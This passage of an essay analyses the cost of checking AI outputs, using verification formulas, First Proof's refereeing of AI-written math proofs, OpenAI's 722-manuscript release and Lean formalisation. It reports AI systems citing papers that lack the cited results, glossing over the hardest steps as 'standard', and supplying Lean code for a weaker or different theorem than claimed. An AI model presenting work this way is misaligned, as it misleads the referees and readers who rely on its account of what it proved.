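where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's own time and w the share of outputs that are good enough. GPT-5's outputs beat the human expert's 39% of the time, so the calculation is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the expert instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the formula becomes (M + R)/w, the same as the cost per correct result above. This gives 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast. With GPT-4o, whose outputs won 12.5% of the time, both methods are slower than doing the task alone.

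Patwardhan and colleagues say they may have underestimated the savings, because reviewers get faster with practice and can improve their instructions after a failed attempt. But they did not include the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic. The graders also judged which version was better, which is easier than checking that every figure is correct.

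In these tasks, reviewing took about a quarter as long as doing the work. In a slow-checking field, R is at least as large as H, so trying the model first could not save time even if w were 100%. But the formula holds only if the expert's own work needs no review. If a person's proof or experiment needs the same check as the model's, the comparison in the table above applies instead.

More recent data on the same 220 tasks suggest a similar saving. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who used AI spent about 23% less time on average, including the time for prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, which makes them about 1.3 times as fast. The researchers also tested GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, working alone. When its output was at least as good as an assisted expert's, it had taken 84% less time. But that figure excludes the time a person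 would need to find out which outputs were good enough. Another language model judged the outputs, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

### When the check makes mistakes

Real checks pass some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. Let p be the probability that an output is correct before the check, s the share of correct outputs that pass, and d the detection rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an output is correct once it has passed is

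ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose half of 1,000 outputs are correct, and a check passes 95% of the correct ones. If the check catches 30% of the wrong ones, 475 correct outputs and 350 wrong ones pass, so an output that passes has a 58% chance of being correct. If it catches 90%, only 50 wrong ones pass, and the chance rises to 90%. A 30% detection rate is plausible because reviewers in the *BMJ* experiments reported about that share of the planted major errors, although a paper with several errors is easier to catch than a paper with one.

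Passing the same check is weaker evidence that an output is correct when fewer of the outputs are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, a check that catches 90% of wrong outputs passes 95 correct outputs and 90 wrong ones, so only about 51% of the outputs that pass are correct.

To decide whether an output is worth requesting at all, we also need the value V of a correct result and the loss L from a false acceptance. On average, one request brings in psV from correct outputs that pass and loses (1 − p)(1 − d)L from wrong ones that pass. It also costs g to produce and c to check. The output is not worth requesting if

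psV ≤ (1 − p)(1 − d)L + g + c

In the slow task, producing an output takes no time, checking it takes 1,000 hours, and the hit rate is 20%. If V and L are each worth 6,000 hours of work, a request with a perfect check has an expected gain of 1,200 hours, which exceeds the 1,000 spent checking, so it is worth making. If the check passes only 95% of correct outputs and catches 90% of wrong ones, the expected gain falls to 1,140 hours and the expected loss from false acceptances is 480. After subtracting the checking time, the request has an expected net loss of 340 hours. Raising the hit rate to 30% changes this to a net gain of 290.

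The user could also accept the output without checking it. If the hit rate is 90% and the other figures stay the same, an unchecked output is worth 4,800 hours on average and a checked one only 4,070, because checking takes more time than it saves by preventing errors. If a false acceptance wastes 60,000 hours, as it might for a bridge, the unchecked output loses 600 hours on average, while the checked one gains 3,530.

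A small change in accuracy can therefore change the best decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how thoroughly to check the result. In that model, slight differences in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch abruptly between doing the task alone, delegating it with a check, and delegating it without one.

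### Long outputs and partial checks

Long outputs are hard to get entirely right. If a proof has 100 steps and each is correct with probability 99%, independently of the others, the whole proof is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the proof has exactly one error, checking ten steps chosen at random would find it only 10% of the time. If all ten steps turn out to be correct, the probability that the whole proof is correct rises only to about 40%, because 90 steps remain unchecked.

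Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analyse what a reader learns from a partial check like this. In their model, an output contains n claims, and an unreliable output contains f false ones. The reader checks b claims at random and accepts the output if all of them are true. An unreliable output passes with probability

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. The researchers prove that if b and f stay fixed, a pass becomes weaker evidence, or at best stays equally strong, as n grows.

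Adding true claims to a faulty output makes it more likely to pass when the reader checks a fixed number of claims. Suppose half of all outputs are reliable, the others contain two false claims each, and the reader checks five claims at random. If each output has 10 claims, an unreliable one passes 22% of the time, and an output that passes has an 82% chance of being reliable. If each has 80 claims, an unreliable one passes 88% of the time, and the chance that a passing output is reliable falls to 53%, barely above the 50% before the check. To keep that chance at 80% or more, the reader would have to check 40 of the 80 claims.

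This effect is much weaker when the number of errors grows with the output's length. If 20% of the claims in every unreliable output are false, the probability falls only from 82% to 76%. Long outputs with very few errors are the hardest case, and models produce more of them as they improve.

Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations, which matched the formula closely. This was expected, because the simulations used claims with known labels, sampled them at random and assumed that the reader judged each one perfectly. Real referees can do better than random sampling by concentrating on the new or difficult steps. But they can also misjudge the steps they check, a possibility that Bańka and Chudziak's model leaves out.

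### An unlimited supply of candidates

One response to a low hit rate is to generate far more candidates and keep those that pass a check. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study a repeated version of this, in which a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and developers retrain the model on those. They prove that the process will eventually find every correct result in a finite domain if the verifier never accepts a wrong result and always has some chance of accepting each correct one, and if the model neither forgets its discoveries nor stops exploring. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

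With an imperfect verifier, the results get worse as the easy discoveries run out. Let M be the probability that a candidate is both correct and new, U the probability that it is wrong, r the probability that the verifier accepts a correct new candidate, and δ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. While new discoveries are rare enough that duplicates hardly matter, the share of wrong results among the newly accepted ones is about

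δU / (rM + δU)

Suppose half of the candidates are wrong, and the verifier accepts every correct one and 1% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the candidates are correct and new, about 5% of the new acceptances are wrong. If only 0.1% are correct and new, because most correct candidates now repeat earlier discoveries, 83% of the new acceptances are wrong, even though the verifier is as accurate as before. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Accepted wrong results enter the training data, where they can lead the model to produce more like them, whereas rejecting a correct result only delays its discovery.

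The researchers also calculate how fast generation costs rise as more correct results are found. They assume that some correct results are much more common than others, with the j-th most common appearing at a rate proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. The cost of finding D different results is then proportional to D^α. If α is 1.5, finding twice as many costs about 2.8 times as much. Nobody has measured α for fields such as research mathematics, and the researchers' values are only illustrations.

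When a check costs far more than a candidate and every candidate needs one, the number of discoveries given by the formula depends on how many checks the budget can pay for, so cheaper generation hardly helps. This agrees with the result for the slow task in the first table. The analysis leaves out checking delays and errors shared by several checks, both of which would make matters worse.

Fast generation can still help if a quick screen selects which candidates go on to the slow check. Suppose that screening 20 candidates for an hour each, and running the 1,000-hour check only on the best one, raises the chance that the checked candidate is correct from 10% to 25%. The average time per correct result falls from 10,000 hours to (1,000 + 20)/0.25, or 4,080 hours.

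*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) sets a limit on what screening can achieve. Lei You, a researcher at the Technical University of Denmark, considers a pool of K candidates, of which a share p are worth checking. A cheap score carries J bits of information about whether a candidate is one of them, and there is time to check B. However the reader uses the scores, the share of checked candidates that are worth the effort is at most

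p + √((ln 2 / 2) × JK/B)

For example, suppose that 1% of 1,000 candidates are worth checking, the score carries 0.001 bits, and there is time for ten checks. The limit on the share of checked candidates that are worth checking is about 20%, so even a poor screen could in principle be very useful. The share achieved in practice depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, on average only 2% to 3% of the ten highest-scoring candidates are worth checking, and screening 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 adds little. Screening more candidates helps much more when a few of them score far above the rest.

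The proof assumes that the candidates are independent and that nobody is trying to mislead the screen. If authors write to score well, or models are trained to, J can fall towards zero, as it does when readers screen manuscripts by the quality of the writing.

### An economy short of checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the comparison between production and checking to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result of task i is

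c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

where w is the expert's wage, t_fb is the time until reality shows whether the result was right, and S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience. The waiting time counts as a cost even when nobody is working, because someone remains responsible for any error that has not come to light. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to fail.

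A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than the wage, and checks the result if checking costs less than a budget based on the task's value. These two conditions divide all tasks into four groups.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

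As computing power grows, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate approaches 100%, but people's experience still limits how many they can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation also reduces this experience, because junior staff gain it by doing the routine work that machines take over. They call this the missing junior loop.

They also predict that firms will use unchecked results when others bear part of the damage. In the earlier example, suppose a false acceptance causes losses of 60,000 hours, of which the firm bears only 6,000. Skipping the check is then the best choice for the firm, which gains 4,800 hours on average, but counting everyone's losses turns that gain into an average loss of 600 hours. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that without investment in verification "we're accumulating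 hidden risk".

These conclusions follow from the formulas' main assumption, which is that computing power lowers the cost of automation but does not enter the cost of verification. When software can do part of a check, such as running tests on a program, that part is classified as production, so "verification" is human work by definition. The model does include tools that help people check faster. It also includes a penalty for using AI to check AI, since both may make the same mistakes, but the penalty is assumed to be large, and its size is not measured.

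The formula's treatment of experience is also questionable in fields where checking is slow. It halves the effective time for an expert with twice the experience, because experts can often foresee how something will turn out. But such a forecast is only a judgement of plausibility. Even an experienced researcher who repeats a cancer experiment has to wait for the cells to grow.

Other economic models treat the human limit as less strict. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), software can do a fixed share of the checking at any volume, and people do as much of the rest as they have time for. If software does 20% and people manage half of the remainder, 60% of the checking gets done. If the volume doubles, the figure falls to 40%, but it never drops below 20%. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes work that is hard to check by nature from work that is hard to check only because nobody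 has built the tools, and predicts that the second difficulty will fade. For mathematics, the outlook therefore depends on how much of a referee's work proof assistants can take over.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes human work that would remain even if software could check everything perfectly. People would still have to decide what they want in the new parts of a task, and the paper assumes that this work grows in proportion to the size of the task. On that assumption, automated checking would greatly reduce human effort, but larger tasks would still require more of it.

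### What the formulas leave out

In the calculations so far, a wrong output has no value once the check has caught it, but in research it often has some. Diósi, for example, corrected Hsu's physics paper and also published a general proof that its assumption was mistaken. If a wrong output that the check catches is worth W on average, the left side of the condition for requesting an output becomes psV + (1 − p)dW. In the example with a deficit of 340 hours, the request breaks even when W is about 470 hours, less than a tenth of the value of a correct result.

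Checking can also teach the person who does it. Working in Lean, for example, showed Fukui where the magic square proof had a gap. This also matters for the missing junior loop, because the core model of Catalini and colleagues assumes that people gain experience from routine work and simulated practice but not from checking. The model may therefore overestimate how much expertise automation destroys. Finding out how much junior staff learn by checking a machine's work, compared with doing the work themselves, would take evidence from outside the model.

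The formulas also include only one check per output, but every reader who wants to verify a published paper has to repeat the reconstruction that Ma describes. If 50 readers each spend 20 hours on this, they spend 1,000 hours in total. One published check that they all trust would take 20 hours, so a check that takes too long to be worthwhile for any single reader may still be worthwhile for the group.

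Wrong outputs are likely to become less valuable as they accumulate. The first failed attempt at a problem may reveal an obstacle nobody had noticed, but later ones often fail for similar reasons, as attempts at the magic square problem did.

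## What referees found when they checked AI proofs written in prose

The previous section used invented figures for its slow task. A project called First Proof provides real ones for short research proofs. Mathematicians who have solved a problem but not yet published the solution give the problem to AI systems, and experts judge the answers.

In February 2026, the organisers published a first batch of ten problems, and mathematicians discussed the AI solutions on a message board without formally grading them. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some of the solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". The organisers recruited referees for the second batch, in June. According to *Nature*, this was the first test to combine research-level problems that were not in the models' training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

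### Ten problems and 39 solutions

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten problems in fields from computability theory to geometry. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to split up the problem and check intermediate work. Every system had 24 hours, no human help, and up to 12 pages per solution. One harness, ProofCouncil, lost one answer to technical faults, which left 39 solutions to grade.

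Thirty experts refereed the solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and editors combined their recommendations into one verdict. "Essentially flawless" meant that any remaining complaints were about style. "Minor revisions" covered easily corrected errors, as well as correct mathematics with poor citations. "Major revisions" meant that repairs would take significant work, and the editors rejected a solution if its strategy was not clearly salvageable.

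Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a specialist to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the correction. A major revision therefore needs a second check after the repair, which adds to the work of checking the proof.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running |
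|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the first two verdicts count as correct, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) were correct. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. Momus's developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run, so its result may understate what it can do.

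Some of the correct solutions impressed the referees. One problem was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and a very irregular extra term can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that the equation can't. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route, with a stronger intermediate result than theirs, and all three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

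### How a referee works through a proof

A referee restates the theorem and compares it with what the proof establishes, looks for the crucial step, rebuilds arguments the author left out, and looks up the cited results. The AI solutions caused difficulties with all of these tasks.

Comparing the theorem with the proof was easier than usual because the referees already knew the answers, which journal referees usually don't. They could quickly reject two solutions in which Momus tried to prove false statements. Other mismatches took closer reading. On a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. On a problem in operator algebras, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited in support a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting, so the rest of the solution had nothing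 to do with the problem.

Referees had more trouble finding the important step because the length of a passage did not reliably show how difficult it was. Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees complained of this repeatedly. The AI solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes calling them "standard arguments" or crediting them to papers that did not contain them. One solution justified the identity (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. On a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, ChatGPT wrote at length about easy material and gave the crucial step one vague paragraph.

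A probability problem illustrates the difficulty. Some coins each land heads with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. With two equal weights and p = 0.6, the total reaches 0.6 only if both coins land heads, which has probability 0.36, so the condition fails. It may hold for every p up to 1/3, but the mathematicians who set the problem could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using partial progress on a conjecture almost 40 years old.

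UCLA's harness and ChatGPT both tried to cover the whole range up to 1/3. They reduced the problem to two lemmas, which they credited to published work that does not seem to contain them. The reduction was correct, but it was the easy part. Referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas, and noticed that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would be a form of another conjecture that is still open. ProofCouncil proved much less, covering only p = 1/k for whole numbers k and p = 2/k for k of at least 6, but it was the only system to pass, so a reader who chose the answer that looked most complete would have chosen a wrong one.

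### False citations and missing arguments

Referees found missing or wrong references in nine of ChatGPT's ten solutions. In seven of them, at least one citation was wrong, did not support the claim, or referred to something that did not exist.

Some of these errors were easy to find. On the problem about four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, then deduced the answer in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed.

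ChatGPT's mistake on the heat equation was harder to see. It cited a result as holding for every starting state, but the result holds only for almost every one, meaning that the exceptions together have probability zero. ChatGPT called this the "key point" of the proof. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. To catch it, a referee has to look up the cited paper and notice a small difference between the statement there and the one the proof needs.

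Missing citations also slow referees down. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting Richard Schwartz's proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands. Two of the proofs copied even his labels, and none of the three credited him. One of the referees was evidently Schwartz, but a referee who didn't know his proof would have had to check the whole argument as if it were new, instead of concentrating on what had changed.

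Rebuilding a missing argument can be a research project. In its solution to the matroid problem, ProofCouncil relied on a "fact" that it said was in the literature. One of its citations covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time trying to prove the fact themselves. They concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and the editors rejected the solution. In operator algebras, a referee judged that ProofCouncil's approach was right but that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up.

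Even correct solutions could be slow to read. UCLA's harness wrote an essentially flawless proof about lattices, but one referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were tangled together and lacked motivation. The same harness used the word "admissible" throughout a topology solution without defining it, so the referees had to work out the meaning. None of the geometry or topology solutions included a figure, although mathematicians in those fields rely on figures.

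Several of the failed solutions included a statement that they were incomplete. ProofCouncil's attempt, for example, stated clearly that it did not prove Guth's theorem, and referees found some real progress in it. Such a statement saves a referee from searching for a gap.

### Marks for not answering

In the second batch, a wrong answer hurt a system's score no more than a blank one, though it took far longer to grade. For the third batch, whose results First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October, the organisers introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

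Thirty experts met on 8 and 9 October to grade solutions from five systems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a system received zero for a problem it declined. A score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. The base models below come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

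| System | Base models | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (declined five) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, was right on three of the five problems it answered. It declined the other five, which halved the referees' reading, but its answers were no more reliable than those of GPT-6 Astra, which answered all ten and got seven right. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model. Every solution it submitted had major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

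A harness can also make things worse. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

The strongest systems did much better than in June. By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems, even though the human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. The June scores are slightly uncertain because some answers fell close to the line between minor and major revisions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT four or five. The batches also used different problems, and ten is a small number. But in October at least one system solved each problem, including those in geometry and topology, whereas three of the ten June problems went unsolved.

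The writing improved less than the mathematics. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. They gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions a negative average score for exposition. Poor exposition makes even a correct proof take longer to check.

### What it costs to read one answer

GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to generate, or $3.60 each. First Proof has not published how long referees spent on each solution, but the length of the meeting allows a rough estimate. Thirty experts working two eight-hour days would total 480 hours. If the other four systems answered every problem, there were 45 solutions, and each took about 10.7 hours of expert time. With two or three referees per solution, that is four or five hours per referee. The same calculation for the June meeting gives 12.3 hours per solution.

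The estimate may be too high, because the experts presumably did not read for the whole of both days. It may also be too low, because some may have finished their reports later. Conditions were unusually favourable for checking, since the proofs were short, a correct human solution existed for comparison, and each referee read several solutions to the same problem. Howlett writes that reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, although much of that is probably waiting rather than reading. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

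If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, refereeing one solution costs about $1,070, almost 300 times what GPT-6 Astra's answer cost to produce. This changes which system is the better buy. ProofCouncil's ten answers cost $1,888, so it spent about $210 on generation for each problem it solved, compared with $5 for GPT-6 Astra. With refereeing included, the cost per correct result is

(189 + 1,070) / 0.9 ≈ $1,400 for ProofCouncil

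(3.60 + 1,070) / 0.7 ≈ $1,530 for GPT-6 Astra

When reading takes this much work, spending 50 times as much on generation can be worthwhile if it raises the success rate from 70% to 90%.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, two days before the First Proof referees met, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems in all. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which reviewed the release four days later, very roughly estimates that the computing time for a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000.

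OpenAI's release included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems and relied on prose for the rest. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Two others depended on a construction that the error also invalidated, so OpenAI withdrew all three. A referee who checked only one of the dependent papers and trusted the construction could have checked everything else in it without discovering that the result had no proof.

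OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, lists the changes, which included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer accounts of which results depended on which. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw any paper it could not fix. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

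Altogether, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) in the first few days. This is not an estimate of how many contain errors, because people can't have fully checked most of them in that time. At 10.7 hours each, refereeing them all would take one person about 7,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The actual time would probably be much longer, because some manuscripts far exceed First Proof's 12-page limit.

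A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI objected that nobody had asked for this work, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Whether or not a boycott is justified, OpenAI chose how many manuscripts to publish at once, and other people do much of the work of reading them.

### What others have checked since

The best-known result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The model proved, in 199 pages, that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The proof has a Lean version, and someone outside OpenAI has rerun the computer check. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the result, so confirming it also removes one source of doubt about them.

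Another manuscript was harder to assess. It deals with a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument takes 62 pages and depends on two other new results from the same release. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had confirmed either result. If each of the three papers independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³, or about 73%, so a referee who wants to be sure has to read all of them.

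Mathematicians sometimes reduce this work for later readers by finding a simpler proof. The Komlós conjecture states that, for any collection of vectors of length at most 1, we can put a plus or minus sign in front of each vector so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed constant, however many vectors and dimensions there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) says that Guo, Fang and Lu released a technical proof that used a lot of advanced machinery and gave a constant of about 7.5. Akbas and Sra lowered the constant to about 6.9 with a further AI-assisted proof.

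Other mathematicians then found that much of the original proof's machinery was needed only for the best possible constant. Bandeira simplified the proof, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary one, which *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* explains for a wider mathematical audience. Readers who only want to know whether the conjecture is true can check the elementary proof instead of the original.

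### What a higher hit rate changes

Suppose that a referee needs c₁ hours to confirm a correct proof and c₀ hours to find a fatal error in a wrong one. If a share h of the proofs are correct, the referee meets (1 − h)/h wrong proofs, on average, for each correct one. Ignoring the cost of generation,

hours per correct result = c₁ + c₀ × (1 − h)/h

A higher hit rate reduces only the second term, the time spent on wrong proofs. The table is based on assumed times of 12 hours to confirm a correct proof and 4 hours to reject a wrong one, which is faster because a referee can stop at the first fatal error.

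| Hit rate | Average hours per proof read | Hours per correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 12.4 |

As the share of correct proofs rises from 50% to 90%, the refereeing time per correct result falls by more than a fifth. But the average time per proof rises, because the referee reads more proofs to the end. Even if the model were always right, a referee who had to confirm each proof by reading it would still spend at least 12 hours per result.

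A model's hit rate doesn't help a referee check the steps of a particular proof. A reader who knows that nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were correct still doesn't know where the hardest step of the next one is, or whether the lemma it cites exists. The record may be good enough for someone who wants to try out an idea and would lose little if it were wrong. But for a mathematician about to spend a year building on the theorem, a 10% chance that it is false may still justify 12 hours of reading.

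Better exposition and accurate citations would reduce those 12 hours, since referees lost time to the lack of both. A proof in Lean would save more time, because the referee would have to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

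## What a proof assistant settles and what it leaves to readers

Even when a proof comes with Lean code, someone has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. This may take a minute for a statement about whole numbers, but it can take longer than refereeing a short prose proof if the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions.

### How Lean checks a proof

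A Lean file contains a statement and its proof, in a language that has no equivalent of "clearly" or "by standard arguments". For example, Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, defines a number n as even if n = r + r for some r. To prove that the square of an even number n is even, the author has to supply an r and derive n² = r + r. If n = k + k, then n² = (k + k)n = kn + kn, so r = kn works.

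People usually write Lean proofs as short commands, such as one that simplifies an expression. Lean expands these into a complete record of the logical steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows the rules and whether the last one yields the statement being proved. The kernel should reject any proof with a wrong step, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the commands. Lean can also list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a theorem depends on. Readers normally expect only three standard ones, so an extra assumption stands out.

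The definitions come mostly from Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines that experts have reviewed. A reader who trusts those definitions only has to read the theorem's statement.

Formalisation used to be slow. Hales's team needed an estimated 20 work-years to formalise its proof of the Kepler conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes how quickly this changed in 2026. In May, Meta released AI formalisations of 26 textbooks, but the formalisations were full of errors. In September, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts found that the formalisation was sound. By November the same task took 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has £1 million over five years to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. In *FLT*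 (2026), a post on the Xena blog, he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof was sound, so mathematicians learned almost nothing new about the theorem from the check. A check is more useful when readers doubt the proof. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, but the first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formalisation confirmed it in November 2026. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups and reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI system whose work led to several corrections to a published proof in quantum complexity theory. After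 the kernel accepts the system's code, other AI agents compare it with the paper, because code can pass the kernel without formalising the intended argument.

### Proving the wrong statement

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another post on Xena, Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code before believing it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

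Buzzard illustrates the first question with a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement without errors, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. An error that makes the theorem easier is worse. Suppose the author requires a, b and c to be positive but accidentally adds the condition c < a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ and can't equal aⁿ + bⁿ, so the statement is trivially true. The kernel would accept a proof of a few lines, and a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might think it was a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

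Sometimes the code is about a different result from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. It published whatever code went with each paper, so a reader has to open the code to learn what it covers.

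Even an accurate statement can be hard to read when Mathlib lacks the concepts it uses. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom proved it in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines. The crucial lines are the roughly 5,600 that contain the definitions, including those of most of the sporadic groups, which belong to no regular family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. If an expert could check 100 lines an hour, the 5,600 lines would take 56 hours, more than four times the 12 hours assumed above for a short proof in prose.

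Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined the wrong group in place of one of the sporadic groups, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because letting extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker than intended but still provable.

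Left to Solve is a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems. It lists 57,410 problems, of which 1,939 already have a Lean statement, and promises that "a proof checker, not a person" decides whether a solution counts. In early December, Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* repeated the site's total. Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech and a long-standing critic of formal verification, objects in *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026) that thousands of the accepted proofs still need someone to judge them. He adds that many turned out to address the wrong question, but does not say how many. The site publishes a list of attempts it has sent back, with reasons. Until people have compared the formal statements with the original problems, the number of accepted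 proofs is only an upper limit on the number of problems solved.

### Running the code and comparing the theorem

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, and checking that can take a lot of time and memory. Anthropic's Fermat proof has 13.4 million lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, he put it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in principle delete files, and ran out of memory almost at once. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even there, compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

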